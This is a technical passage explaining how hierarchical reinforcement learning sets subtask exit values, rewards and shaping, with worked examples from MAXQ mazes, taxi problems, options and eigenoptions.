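The exit values that fix the problem in the maze, −2 and −6, are the main-task values of the two end states. Such values are hard for a designer to set, because knowing that the lower door is worth −6 requires knowing the best route from there to the goal. In a larger task, the designer would need to know the best behaviour in everything that follows, and an agent that already knew this would have solved much of the main task.

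The guess doesn't have to be exact, however. In the maze, only the gap between the two exit values affects the choice of door, so 0 and −4 work as well as −2 and −6. For the cell in the table, any gap greater than 2 is enough. A person who knows that the lower door leads to a long detour could choose a large enough gap without working out either value.

*Exit* can use main-task values as its exit values and remain a subtask about leaving a room, because it can stop only beyond a door. Sutton and colleagues advise making a subtask's stopping values differ from the estimated state values, but they were concerned with options that can stop anywhere and so become copies of the main task. When the main task finishes at the same moment as the option, Liu and Jing set the exit reward to zero, because no later reward remains to be earned.

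With equal exit values, *Exit* stays the same wherever the goal is, like a doorway option with its own reward. The table does not show this advantage. The correct exit values change when the goal moves, so the robot has to learn *Exit* again. Methods that guarantee hierarchical optimality have to include information about the goal in the subtask, and in general each subtask then depends on the entire state.

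### Correcting the exit values by repeated solution

The designer's first guess need not be final. Dean and Lin (1995), in *Decomposition Techniques for Planning in Stochastic Domains*, divide a planning problem into regions, solve each one separately and combine the solutions. As Dietterich describes it, their iterative method works like this:

1. Guess a value for every state in which a region's subtask can end.
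2. Find the best policy for each region, given those guesses.
3. Hold these policies fixed, solve the high-level problem, and compute what each end state is now worth in the main task.
4. Replace the guesses with the computed values and repeat.

In the two-room maze, the first round might start by valuing both doors at 0. The planner finds the shortest way out of the left room and the shortest way to the goal in the right room, then computes door values of −2 and −6. In the second round, it solves the left room with these values and gets the best policy. Two rounds are enough because the robot never returns to the left room. When the robot can move both ways between regions, a new policy in one region changes the values at the edges of its neighbours, which may then need new policies.

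The process converges to a result that Dietterich calls hierarchically optimal in one passage and recursively optimal in another, and that Ronald Parr calls simply optimal. All three descriptions are correct when every action is available in every region and the exit values have reached their true levels.

However, the planner has to solve all the subtasks again in every round, which Dietterich notes isn't always faster than solving the original problem without a hierarchy. The guarantee also requires each subtask to use the full state, which gives up MAXQ's main efficiency gain.

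### Preparing for every possible exit value

Parr (1998), in *Flexible Decomposition Algorithms for Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Problems*, avoids both the guess and the repetition by building a collection of policies for each region in advance, so that at least one is close to the best whatever the exits turn out to be worth. The high-level policy later chooses from this collection.

The method relies on the fact that, for a fixed policy, the value of any state in the region is a linear function of the exit values. The algorithm starts with one policy. It then uses linear programming, which optimises a linear quantity under linear constraints, to find the exit values for which the current collection of policies performs worst. It adds the best policy for those values and repeats until the worst error falls below a chosen limit.

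Parr tested his algorithm on a room with 25 states and two exits, where moves went in an unintended direction 20% of the time. The room has 4²⁵ possible policies. An earlier approach lays a fine grid over the possible exit values and solves the room once for every grid point. With exit values between 0 and 20 and an error limit of 0.01, the grid would require 4 million policies, while Parr's algorithm needed 22. With a limit of 0.001, the grid would require 400 million, and the algorithm still needed 22. The computation took a few seconds.

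A room with two exits needs more than two policies because the agent's movement is unreliable. When one exit is worth only slightly more than the other, the agent can head straight for it and accept a small risk of leaving through the wrong one. As the gap grows, the best policy takes a longer route that stays close to the walls and away from the worse exit. Exit values therefore determine both where the agent tries to end a subtask and how much effort it puts into avoiding the other endings.

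The collection can be reused for any task that contains the same room, which suits an agent that will meet many such tasks. But the algorithm must consider a linear program for every combination of entry point, state, action and policy, which becomes burdensome in a large region. Parr's approach also doesn't guarantee that the collection will stay small, and it suits only problems whose regions are connected by a few states. Dietterich judged it "quite inefficient" and concluded from both lines of work that learning good exit values is possible in principle, but "in practice, we must rely on the programmer" to specify them.

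### Letting the parent choose the ending

Dietterich mentions a simpler version of the same idea. A programmer who is unsure which of a few sets of exit values to use can define several copies of the subtask, identical except for those values, and let the parent learn which copy to call. In the maze, one copy could leave by the upper door and another by the lower door. From the cell in the table, the parent would compare −5 − 2 = −7 with −3 − 6 = −9 and call the first copy. The parent learns these numbers from the main-task reward, so the programmer doesn't have to guess the value of each door.

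*Composing Reinforcement Learning Policies, with Formal Guarantees* (2024) applies this principle to an agent that moves through a network of rooms. Each room has one low-level policy for each direction in which the agent can leave, and a planner chooses the direction whenever the agent enters a room. The designer has to list the exits but doesn't have to assign values to them.

This works well when the exits are few and easy to name. Each added exit means more policies to train and more children for the parent to choose from. Parr's 22 policies also show that one policy per exit can be too few to get a near-perfect result when movement is unreliable. Some subtasks have no short list of endings. A robot that puts down a box can leave it in thousands of slightly different positions, and writing a separate subtask for each would be impractical.

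*A Compact, Hierarchically Optimal Q-function Decomposition* (Marthi, Russell and Andre, 2006) keeps a single subtask and has the parent supply its exit values. While running the child subtask, the agent considers how each choice affects the value of the ending for the parent. These values depend on everything that happens later, but the paper's answer is that the child needs to consider only the variables that matter to the parent and that the child can change, rather than the whole state. In the taxi problem, the passenger's destination matters a great deal to *Root*, but *Get* can ignore it because nothing the taxi does during *Get* changes it. In the maze, the robot's choice of door changes where it starts in the right room, so *Exit* has to consider the goal's position. How much of the state the child can ignore therefore depends on how the subtask and the rest of the task affect each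 other.

### The rule of 0 and −100

In the MAXQ experiments, Dietterich used a much simpler rule. The designer marks some of a subtask's end states as goals and gives them an exit value of 0. Every other end state gets the same penalty, such as −100, large enough that ending in a goal state is always better. Dietterich reports that this worked very well on the problems tested.

The rule is easy for a domain expert to apply, because the expert only has to decide which endings count as success. Ease of use has mattered in the adoption of MAXQ. Developers usually write the layered behaviour of video game characters by hand. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (2010) considers several hierarchical methods for such characters and reports that MAXQ was the easiest to understand and to get good results from quickly.

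The rule is simple because it ignores differences in value between successes. If both doors of the maze count as goals, the robot in the table takes the lower one and earns −9. The designer could mark only the upper door as a goal, which gives the right answer for that cell. But in a larger maze with the same exit values and doors farther apart, some cell might be one move from the lower door and nine from the upper. From there, the robot would walk nine moves to avoid the penalty and earn −11, although the lower door would have given −7. The rule can express "take the nearest door" or "always take the upper door", but not the better policy of taking the upper door unless it is more than four moves farther.

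It also penalizes all failures equally. If *Get* can end with an empty fuel tank or with the passenger asking the taxi to come back in five minutes, both endings receive a penalty of 100, and the taxi has no reason to prefer the second.

When movement is unreliable, the size of the penalty also affects which route the agent takes. Suppose a direct route carries a 1% chance of drifting through the wrong door. A penalty of 100 lowers the route's expected return by 1 point, as much as an extra move would, while the true gap of 4 points lowers it by only 0.04. An agent trained with the larger penalty will make detours that the main task doesn't justify, like the wall-hugging policies in Parr's room. A penalty that is too small makes failure the better choice, as a penalty of 100 does when success takes 150 moves at −1 each and failure is nearby. A designer who uses the rule therefore needs at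 least a rough idea of how long the subtask should take.

### Two rooms that send a robot back and forth

Dietterich found it easy to make mistakes when deciding which end states count as goals, and the worst of these mistakes prevent the agent from ever finishing. One can occur after the robot in the maze gains a fourth action, moving west, which lets it return to the left room. The designer defines the right room's subtask much like the left room's, so that it ends successfully when the robot reaches the goal or leaves the room.

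Suppose the robot has just come through the upper door.

1. It is two moves from the goal and one move from the left room. Both endings count as success and have an exit value of 0.
2. Going to the goal would earn −2 by the subtask's reward, and going back west would earn −1. The robot goes west, and the subtask ends.
3. The robot is in the left room, so *Root* calls *Exit*. The nearest door is one move east. The robot takes it, earns −1, and the subtask ends successfully.
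4. The robot is back where it started and has lost two points. It repeats the cycle forever.

Each subtask ends after a single move, which is the best any policy could do under that subtask's own reward. *Root* can't break the cycle because it has only one useful subtask to call in each room. Only a robot that starts in the right room, closer to the goal than to either door, will reach the goal.

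Counting only the goal as success fixes the bug. Leaving the right room then has an exit value of −100, so going west would earn −101, while going to the goal still earns −2. Correct exit values would also have prevented the loop. The cell to the west is three moves from the goal and is worth −3, so going back would earn −1 − 3 = −4. The bug arises because leaving a room counts as success regardless of where the robot ends up.

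A similar mistake was possible in a larger experiment. Parr had designed a maze of hallways and intersections, each 12 squares by 12, and Dietterich built a MAXQ hierarchy for it. One subtask was to leave a hallway and enter an intersection. Dietterich had to specify that it must be a different intersection from the one where the robot had started, because otherwise the easiest solution was to take one step back. Parr's own method doesn't need this precaution because it learns each part of the behaviour from its effect on the whole task, and stepping back doesn't bring the robot closer to its destination.

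With carefully defined goals, MAXQ-Q converged about ten times faster than a flat learner in this maze. But the subtasks needed almost all of the state information, and the agent had to store 52,043 values. The flat learner needed fewer than 16,704, and Parr reported 4,300 for the method based on partial policies.

### What the taxi experiment tested

Dietterich's main experiment used a harder version of the taxi problem. Each move went in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and to each side with probability 0.1. After the taxi had picked up the passenger and moved one square away, the passenger changed destination with probability 0.3. Dietterich added the destination change to put the hierarchy at a disadvantage, since a taxi that has committed to *Navigate* drives to the old destination before it can respond.

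Dietterich compared four learners, tuned the settings of each one separately and averaged the results over 100 runs:

| Learner | Values stored in the basic taxi problem | Result in the harder version |
|---|---|---|
| Flat Q-learning | 3,000 | Slow start, but eventually optimal |
| MAXQ-Q, full state in every subtask | 14,000 | Better start, but slower to converge than flat learning |
| MAXQ-Q, irrelevant parts of the state left out | 632 | Best hierarchical policy after about 40,000 steps |
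| The same, gradually switching to a fresh choice at every step | 632 | Optimal |

The flat learner took about twice as many steps to reach the level of the best hierarchical policy, then surpassed it. Splitting the task into subtasks sped up convergence only when, within each subtask, information irrelevant to that subtask could be left out.

The experiment is weak evidence about exit values, though. *Get* ends when the passenger is aboard, *Put* when the passenger has been delivered, and *Navigate* when the taxi reaches its target square. Each subtask has only one useful ending, so the designer has nothing to guess. Cao and Ray later used the same kind of taxi problem as an example where setting all exit values to zero already gives a hierarchically optimal policy. The experiment therefore supports giving subtasks their own rewards when the endings are obvious, but it doesn't show that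 programmers can value endings well when a subtask has several.

### Estimating exit values from experience

Dietterich proposed that the agent improve its exit values while it learns. Each time a subtask stops, the agent would move the exit value of that end state slightly towards the parent's current estimate of the state's value. This applies Dean and Lin's method in small steps instead of solving everything again in each round. Dietterich expected it to converge to the best policy that the hierarchy and its simplified states allow, but did not test it.

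Cao and Ray tested a closely related method, and it failed. They argue that an exit value differs from an ordinary prediction because changing it gives the subtask a new problem to learn. An early underestimate can persist. If the agent wrongly values the upper door at −20, it trains the subtask to avoid that door and then collects little experience that could correct the mistake.

Their own method treats each exit value as an unknown quantity and maintains a probability distribution over what it might be:

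1. The agent begins with distributions that favour no ending over another.
2. It draws an exit value at random from each distribution and trains the subtasks with these values.
3. When a parent task finishes, the agent looks back at each child it called. It adds up the discounted main-task reward that arrived after the child stopped, together with the parent's own exit value, and records the sum as an observation of what the child's ending was worth.
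4. It updates the distribution from the most recent observations, which are more reliable than the early ones, and draws again.

Because the values are random draws, an ending that looks poor occasionally gets a high value, and the agent tries it again. The draws vary less as evidence accumulates.

Cao and Ray ran the method on two problems in which exit values matter. In a modified taxi world, the taxi could put the passenger down at any of the four marked squares and received no reward for finishing the task. *Navigate* therefore needed an exit value that favoured the correct square. The other problem was a hallway maze from Parr's work, with 4,320 states. In both, agents with all exit values set to zero did worse than agents with values the researchers set by hand. Agents that estimated their exit values learned policies as good as those learned with the hand-set values, and often learned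 them faster. The simpler step-by-step update did no better than recursive optimality in the taxi world and failed to converge in the hallways.

The comparison between the two ways of estimating exit values is imperfect because the learners also differed. The successful agents also learned a model of the environment and practised on simulated episodes, while the simpler update ran on ordinary MAXQ. But ordinary MAXQ learned good policies when its exit values were set by hand, which suggests that the simpler update caused the failure, rather than MAXQ itself.

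Learning with a model and simulated practice takes much more computation. On the ordinary taxi problem, where exit values aren't needed, 500 episodes took Cao and Ray's agent 205 seconds and standard MAXQ about 2 seconds. The extra computation may be justified in tasks where real steps should be kept to a minimum, such as moving a robot. Someone still has to design the hierarchy, because the method estimates the value of each ending but doesn't determine which endings a subtask should have.

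Cao and Ray also compared their agent with one based on ALisp, a language for writing partial policies. The ALisp agent learns full estimates of the reward that follows each subtask. It also found hierarchically optimal policies, but slowly, especially in the hallways. They explain that it learns more than it needs, because a subtask will choose the right ending if that ending is worth enough more than the others. The same reasoning supports using an expert's rough guess in the modified taxi world, where anyone who knows the passenger's destination can say which of the four squares is best. In the two-room maze, knowing which door is better isn't enough, because the robot also has to weigh the door against the distance to it.

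## Keeping the main task's costs inside the subtask

In MAXQ, a subtask receives the main-task reward along the way as well as an exit value, so a robot heading for a door is penalized for every move. Many other methods reward an option only for reaching its goal, or for reaching it quickly, regardless of how much main-task reward is lost on the way. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999) included the main-task reward in their definition of subgoals for options, but every reward in their example was zero, so the example could not show what a designer loses by leaving it out.

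### A shortcut through a penalty region

Sutton and colleagues later built a gridworld that does show it. The world has 72 cells plus a goal, arranged as two rooms joined by a single hallway cell. The agent starts in the left room and earns +1 for reaching the goal in the right room, which ends the episode. Every step that ends in a grey region between the start and the hallway earns −1, and every other step earns 0. The discount factor is 0.99.

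The best route runs down from the start and along the bottom of the left room, around the grey region. It reaches the goal on the eighteenth move, for a return of 0.99¹⁷, or about 0.843. Even one step in the grey region on the way to the goal would make the return worse than that of never moving, because the penalty comes earlier than the goal reward and is discounted less.

Every route to the goal passes through the hallway, which makes it an obvious subgoal. A *shortest-path* subtask gives a reward of -1 for every step, inside or outside the grey region, and ends at the hallway. The option trained on it goes straight through the grey region. A *reward-respecting* subtask for the same hallway adds up the main-task rewards, plus a value for the state where the option stops. The option trained on this subtask goes down and around the grey region.

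Sutton and colleagues then gave each option in turn to a planner that also had the four single moves. The planner worked from models of the moves and the option, which the agent had learned during 50,000 random steps. It picked states at random and updated the value of each one:

V(s) ← the largest, over all options o, of r(s, o) + Σ p(s′ | s, o) V(s′)

Here r(s, o) is the main-task reward the option accumulates, and p(s′ | s, o) is the probability that the option stops in s′, discounted for the time it takes. A single move counts as a one-step option. An option affects the plan only in states where it gives the largest total.

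The reward-respecting option reaches the hallway in 12 moves. Six more lead to the goal, so the hallway is worth 0.99⁵, or about 0.951. Suppose, as an illustration, that the shortcut takes 8 moves and that its third, fourth and fifth moves end in grey cells. With correct values, the totals at the start are:

- around the region: 0 + 0.99¹² × 0.951 = 0.843
- through the region: −2.91 + 0.99⁸ × 0.951 = −2.03

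On these numbers, the shortest-path option loses even to the worst single move, so it contributes nothing to the value of the start.

In the experiment, planning with the reward-respecting option was much faster than planning with single moves alone, while planning with the shortest-path option was slower. Sutton and colleagues measured speed in look-ahead operations, each of which evaluates one option in one state. Each update takes four operations with the four moves alone and five with an added option. *Toward Discovering Options that Achieve Faster Planning* (2022) states the general rule that the computation in each planning iteration grows in proportion to the average number of options available in a state. An option that never gives the largest total therefore adds 25% to the work here without speeding up planning. The reward-respecting option added the same work to each update but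 reduced the total number of operations.

The planner found the best policy in every case because it could fall back on single moves, so the bad option only slowed planning. A high-level policy that had only the shortest-path option for leaving the left room would have to take the penalties.

### What the subtask adds up

Sutton and colleagues define any subtask by two functions. The *cumulant* c gives the number to add at each step. The *stopping value* z gives the worth of the state where the option stops, which makes it an exit value. If an option starts in state s and stops after K steps, its value in the subtask is

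v(s) = E[c(S₁) + γc(S₂) + … + γᴷ⁻¹c(S_K) + γᴷ⁻¹z(S_K)]

where S₁ is the state after one step, and so on. In words, this is the expected discounted sum of whatever the subtask counts, plus the discounted worth of the ending. Solving the subtask means finding the policy and the stopping rule that make v(s) as large as possible.

In a reward-respecting subtask, c is the main-task reward. The stopping value takes the agent's own estimate of the state's main-task value and adds a bonus for some feature that the option should seek. To define the bonus, Sutton and colleagues describe each state by features x₁(s), x₂(s) and so on, and estimate its value as the weighted sum w₁x₁(s) + w₂x₂(s) + …, written w·x(s). For a chosen feature i, the stopping value is

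zᵢ(s) = w·x(s) − wᵢxᵢ(s) + w̄ᵢxᵢ(s)

The last two terms replace the feature's current weight wᵢ with a *bonus weight* w̄ᵢ, which should be one of the highest values wᵢ takes over time. The option therefore earns a *stopping bonus* of (w̄ᵢ − wᵢ)xᵢ(s) on top of the state's estimated value. The bonus is zero where the feature is absent. In the gridworld, each cell has its own feature, which is 1 in that cell and 0 elsewhere. Stopping in the hallway is then worth the bonus weight, and stopping in any other cell is worth that cell's estimated value.

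The option stops wherever stopping is worth at least as much as continuing. With a bonus weight of 1, the learned option stopped at the hallway or the goal. It returned to the hallway from nearby cells in the right room, and it finished the task from cells near the goal.

This leaves less for an expert to guess than MAXQ does. Someone has to supply the features, choose which ones get an option and set the bonus weights. The agent's estimates can supply the value of every other ending, including comparisons like the one between the two doors in Dietterich's maze. The two-room experiment doesn't test this, though, because the agent's value estimates were still zero when it learned the options. Stopping was therefore worth the bonus weight in the hallway and nothing in any other cell.

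Sutton and colleagues recommend such subtasks only for features whose weight changes over time. For example, if a delivery robot's customers move around a building, each doorway is valuable on some days and nearly worthless on others, and a ready-made option for reaching it lets the robot replan quickly. If the weight never changed, the agent could learn it once and would have nothing to replan. The features can come from a domain expert or a neural network. *The Oak Architecture* (NeurIPS) describes a design in which the agent keeps constructing features and posing subtasks for itself.

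### How a large bonus buys harm

An option can count every main-task cost and still choose to incur it, if the bonus is large enough. Sutton and colleagues trained the hallway option with four bonus weights and planned with each result:

| Bonus weight | Learned option | Planning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Avoids the grey region, and heads more for the goal once in the right room | Fastest at first, slower later |
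| 1 | Avoids the grey region, and stops at the hallway or the goal | Much faster than with the shortest-path option |
| 10 | Behaves in between | Keeps most of the advantage |
| 100 | Takes the shortest path to the hallway | About as slow as with the shortest-path option |

The change comes from the discount factor of 0.99, which makes the bonus about 1% larger for each move saved. With a bonus of 1, saving a move adds 0.01, and no amount of time saved could make up for the penalty for a grey step. With a bonus of 100, saving one move adds about as much as one penalty takes away.

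The illustrative shortcut from above gives a threshold. Call the bonus weight B.

1. The safe route takes 12 moves and crosses no grey cells. It earns 0.99¹¹B, or 0.895B.
2. The shortcut takes 8 moves and crosses three grey cells. It earns 0.99⁷B − 2.91, or 0.932B − 2.91.
3. The shortcut wins when the difference, about 0.037B, exceeds 2.91. That happens once B is above about 80.

At B = 100 the option earns 90.3 by the shortcut and 89.5 by the safe route, so it takes the shortcut. This raises its own return by 0.8 but lowers the main-task return from 0.843 to −2.03. The threshold also depends on the discount factor. With γ = 0.9 and the same two routes, a bonus of about 13 is enough to make the option take the shortcut, so a designer can't safely copy a bonus weight from one task to another.

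A weight of 10 is too small to make the shortcut worthwhile in this illustration, but it distorts the option elsewhere. The goal gives a reward of only 1, so an option that starts beside it would do better by its own reward to walk back to the hallway and collect nearly 10. With a weight of 0.1, the hallway is worth much less than the goal, so the option does better by walking on through it, and the subtask becomes almost a copy of the main task. Sutton and colleagues give a similar explanation for this option's fast start in planning, that the option itself was close to the best overall policy.

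The weight of 1 worked well partly because it was close to the hallway's true main-task value of about 0.951, which it overstated by 5%. Sutton and colleagues read the result at 10 as a sign that the method tolerates a rough choice of weight. It did in this gridworld, where the option still avoided the grey region despite a tenfold error, but a designer has to know the rough size of the main task's rewards to keep the error that small.

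### Options that leave out the reward on purpose

Some researchers omit the main-task reward deliberately. Machado, Bellemare and Bowling introduced *eigenoptions* in *A Laplacian Framework for Option Discovery in Reinforcement Learning* (2017). An agent finds them in four steps:

1. It learns which states lead to which, and so obtains a graph of the environment.
2. It computes eigenvectors of the graph's Laplacian, a matrix that describes how something would spread over the graph. Each eigenvector e assigns a number e(s) to every state. In the smoothest eigenvectors, well-connected states have similar numbers, and weakly connected regions, such as two rooms with one door, have different ones.
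3. It trains an option on the subtask reward e(s′) − e(s) for moving from s to s′, and another option on the same reward with the sign reversed.
4. Each option stops in states where no action promises a positive return, such as the peak of its eigenvector.

*Eigenoption Discovery through the Deep Successor Representation* (2017) replaces the graph with the *successor representation*, a table of how often the agent should expect to visit each state when starting from each other state, with later visits discounted. The table's eigenvectors serve the same purpose, and the agent can learn the table from experience.

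When the step rewards are added up, the intermediate values of e cancel, leaving only the difference between its values at the end and the start. If e is −0.2 at the start of a trip and 0.2 at the end, every route earns a total of 0.4 before discounting. A route through a penalty region therefore earns as much as a route around it, and discounting favours the shorter one.

Lintunen and Machado (2026) point out in *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* that eigenoptions need no reward to get started, which is an advantage when rewards are rare. Their agent, Wayfarer, discovers Laplacian options from screen images while it plays. On ten Atari games chosen for their difficulty, its median score after 100 million frames was 2.51 times that of a version without options. In the detective game Private Eye, one option learned within the first 6% of training to take the investigator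 all the way to the gun, a key item. Reaching the gun with single actions takes about 600 correctly ordered decisions.

Two things limit the damage that such options can do in Wayfarer. First, the network that decides when to call an option learns from the game's score and also learns to act without options, so it can stop calling an option that lowers the score. Second, some hazards affect the agent's movements. In Montezuma's Revenge, options from the first room avoided deadly skulls in rooms the agent had never seen, perhaps because dying interrupts the movement that earns their reward. A grey cell in the two-room world doesn't interrupt movement, so an eigenoption cannot detect it.

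Kotamreddy and Machado (2025), in *A Study of Value-Aware Eigenoptions*, found that eigenoptions supplied in advance sped up learning in grids of four and nine rooms. In nearly every layout, they beat options that lead to doorways. When the agent had to discover the options while using them, it did much worse in a few runs because it went from one option to the next and missed a goal it had come close to. These grids had a reward at the goal and no penalties, so the agent lost no reward by using options that ignore penalties.

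In *Reward-Aware Proto-Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Tse, Chandrasekar and Machado (2025) put the main task's costs back into the subtask. They replace the successor representation, which weights a path between two states by its length, with a *default representation*, which multiplies the path's weight by exp(r/λ) for each reward r along it, where λ is a setting. With λ = 1.3, which they used in a related experiment, an ordinary step with a reward of −1 multiplies the weight by about 0.46. A tile with a reward of −20 multiplies it by about 0.0000002, so a path through one such tile contributes almost nothing.

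In four gridworlds with −20 tiles, options from this representation kept the agent away from the tiles better than ordinary eigenoptions did. The agent visited slightly fewer states, because detours used up steps. It also learned to collect reward faster, since ordinary eigenoptions often first led the agent to the goal by a low-reward path. When every state has the same reward, the two methods behave alike. Tse and colleagues tested only worlds small enough to store in a table, and they warn that exponentials of large negative rewards can make the computation unstable.

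### Four rooms with unreliable moves

Sutton and colleagues also compared reward-respecting options with three alternatives. They used the four-room grid in which they had examined option-critic, where moves often go astray and steps in a grey region cost 1. Each method supplied four options, and the planner again had the single moves as well. The methods differ in what their subtasks add up and in how they value stopping:

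| Method | Added at each step | Value of stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-respecting | Main-task reward | Estimated main-task value, with a bonus weight of 1 for one hallway |
| Shortest-path | −1 | 0 at one hallway, forbidden elsewhere |
| Eigenoptions | Change in an eigenvector's number | 0 |
| Option-critic | Main-task reward | Estimated main-task value |

Planning was fastest with the reward-respecting options, followed by the shortest-path options, the eigenoptions and the option-critic options. The shortest-path options came second because the reward-respecting options also took the shortest path across most of the grid, differing mainly around the grey region in the lower-left room. With fewer penalties, the gap between the two would presumably shrink.

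Option-critic finished last even though it trains on the main-task reward, because its options were hard to tell apart and poorly trained in many of the states the planner considered.

The eigenoptions' ranking applies only to planning. Eigenoptions are meant mainly for exploration, and this planner didn't need to explore because it already had models of the world. *Finding Options that Minimize Planning Time* (2018) notes that options useful for learning may not be useful for planning, and vice versa. Lintunen and Machado leave planning with Wayfarer's options to future work, so Wayfarer's Atari scores don't contradict the four-room result.

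Planning with single moves alone was an exception to the general pattern. It started more slowly than planning with eigenoptions but overtook it and ended slightly above every other method, including the reward-respecting options. Sutton and colleagues reply that this lead may not mean anything, because the curves show the planner's estimate of the start state's value, not the return an agent would earn. Several estimates ended above the highest possible return in this world. The researchers attribute this to maximisation bias, which arises because a planner that always takes the largest of several noisy estimates tends to pick ones that are too high.

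The reply is reasonable because a planner with options and single moves can choose any policy that a planner with only single moves can. If the planner with only single moves stays ahead, the cause must be errors in the models or the estimates. To check actual performance, Sutton and colleagues repeated the planning experiments, let an agent follow the current plan from the start after each update, and averaged its returns over 30 runs. The curves were noisier and the differences between methods harder to see, although option-critic still did poorly. There is therefore good evidence that reward-respecting options speed up early planning, but it gives no reason to expect a better final policy.

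All of this took place in grids small enough for the agent to keep a separate value for every cell, with simple subgoals at the hallways. Sutton and colleagues ran the options step first, then the models, then the planning. They leave richer features and running all the steps at the same time for future work.

### Costs that the main task leaves out

A reward-respecting subtask inherits the main task's penalties exactly as the designer wrote them. Suppose the designer of the two-room world had forgotten the −1 for grey cells. Only the discount would then distinguish the routes, so the reward-respecting option would take the same shortcut as the shortest-path option. If the grey region stood for a flower bed or a busy pavement, the shortcut would do the same harm as before, and neither the option's reward nor the main-task return would reflect it.

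Some designers record harm separately from the reward. *Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Gorbov, Latyshev and Panov, 2026) simulates a four-legged robot in a maze, where each step too close to a wall adds 1 to a cost. In a C-shaped maze, the average cost per episode of up to 500 steps must be at most 25. A high-level policy sets a nearby subgoal at regular intervals, and the low-level policy gets more reward the closer it gets to that subgoal. Neither this reward nor the main-task reward includes the cost, so adding the main-task reward to the low level would not make the robot any safer.

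Gorbov and colleagues first tried to solve this at the high level by choosing safe subgoals. This lowered the cost substantially, but it still varied widely between runs, because the robot could break the rule on its way to a safe subgoal, for example by accelerating too hard. So they also added a safety term to the low-level training. A learned world model predicts where the current policy would take the robot a few steps later, and a second model estimates the probability that this position is safe. Training then favours actions that raise that probability.

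With both parts, the robot reached the goal in 88% of test episodes at an average cost of 15.2. That average met the limit, but the spread over five training runs was 17.3, so an individual run may have exceeded it. Gorbov and colleagues had to find by trial how much weight to give the low-level safety term against progress, which is the same difficulty that a stopping bonus raises. The method learns what is unsafe from the cost signal, so it can protect only against harms that somebody has written into that signal.

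## Rewarding progress within a subtask

Gorbov and colleagues' robot receives more reward the closer it gets to its subgoal. Designers add progress rewards like this one when an untrained agent would hardly ever reach its subgoal by chance and so would have nothing to learn from.

Popov, Heess and colleagues ran into this problem with a simulated robot arm in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2017). The arm had 7.5 seconds to pick up a Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. With a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise, agents learned to lift a brick, and to stack one that was already in the gripper. They learned nothing on the full task with the same reward, because random movements almost never produce a grasp followed by a stack.

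Popov and colleagues then rewarded the stages in between. At each step the agent earned one of these amounts, depending on how far it had got:

| Stage | Reward |
|---|---|
| Moving the fingers towards the first brick | Rises from 0 to 0.125 |
| Fingers around the brick | 0.125 |
| Brick at least 3 cm above the table | 0.25 |
| Carrying the brick towards the second one | Rises from 0.25 to 0.5 |
| Bricks stacked | 1 |

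With only the rewards for lifting and stacking, agents learned to grasp, but very slowly. A reward for reaching the brick sped this up, but they still learned nothing beyond grasping. They solved the whole task only when given the two rising rewards, and then needed fewer than 10 million steps.

Booth, Knox and colleagues say that the reward matching the true aim is often given too rarely to learn from, so experts commonly replace it with a denser one that they find by trial and error.

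### Distance to the subgoal

When a high-level policy sets subgoals as positions, the usual progress reward is the distance to the subgoal with a minus sign:

r = −‖f(s′) − g‖

Here g is the subgoal, s′ is the state after the step, and f picks out the part of the state that the subgoal refers to, such as the robot's coordinates. *Hierarchical Soft Actor-Critic for Sparse-Reward Long-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Elashaal, Hfaiedh and colleagues, 2026) uses this form for simulated search and rescue. Its high-level policy picks a subgoal every K steps and learns from the main-task reward collected in that time, while its low-level policy learns from the distance. The agent did better than a flat learner, but the flat learner lacked the whole hierarchy, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the distance reward.

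This reward can discourage the robot from reaching the subgoal when an obstacle blocks the straight line to it. Suppose the subgoal is two cells east of the robot, with a wall between them, and the way round is three moves north, two east and three south. Counting distance in cells, the robot earns −3, −4, −5, −4, −3, −2, −1 and 0 on the way, a total of −22. If it stays where it is, it earns −2 per step. Waiting is better over 10 steps, when it earns −20, but the detour is better over 12, when waiting earns −24. The low-level policy's behaviour therefore depends on how long the high-level policy leaves the subgoal in place.

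Zhang (2025), in *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications*, identifies the same fault in several hierarchical methods and corrects the distance using a graph. The graph records the states the agent visits and links those it has moved between. A network trained on the graph gives pairs of states a high score if the agent often moves between them, and the low-level reward includes this score. The change improved two existing methods in simulated robot mazes but roughly doubled their running time. The graph treats every move as reversible, so the method suits mazes better than tasks where the robot can fall off a ledge.

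### Paying for the change in distance

Another remedy is to reward the decrease in distance at each step instead of the distance itself. In the example above, the robot would lose 1 for each of the three moves north and gain 1 for each of the other five. The detour would earn a total of 2 and waiting would earn 0, no matter how many steps the option runs beyond eight.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out the general form, called potential-based shaping. The designer chooses a *potential* Φ(s), a number for every state that is higher where the agent is better placed. Each move from s to s′ then earns an extra reward of

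F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

For an option that passes through the states s₀, s₁, … s_K in K steps, the discounted extra rewards are

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and so does the term for every other state in the middle. They all cancel, and what remains is

γᴷΦ(s_K) − Φ(s₀)

The sum doesn't depend on the route the agent takes. Ng and colleagues proved that, under their conditions on how episodes end, adding F leaves the best policy unchanged. They also proved that, without further knowledge of the environment, a designer can't guarantee this for any other reward for moving between states.

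The agent can't influence Φ(s₀) because it has already started in s₀. The other term shrinks towards zero if a task never ends and γ is below 1, but a subtask does end, and the agent's choices affect both K and s_K. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example in which an agent can end an episode with a reward of 0 in a state with a potential of 1,000, or with a reward of 100 in a state with a potential of 10. With shaping, the first ending is worth 1,000γ and the second is worth 100 + 10γ, so the agent prefers the worse ending whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

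Grześ solves this by setting the potential to zero in whatever state the episode ends. The state can keep its usual potential in episodes that pass through it. For options, a doorway therefore has zero potential for an option that ends there and its usual potential for an option that continues through it. If a time limit cuts an option off, the potential must also be zero in the state where it stops.

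### Two doors and a badly drawn potential

The two-room maze shows how a nonzero potential at the states where an option ends affects that option. From the same starting cell as before, the robot needs five moves to leave by the upper door and three to leave by the lower. With the correct exit values of −2 for the upper door and −6 for the lower, it takes the upper door.

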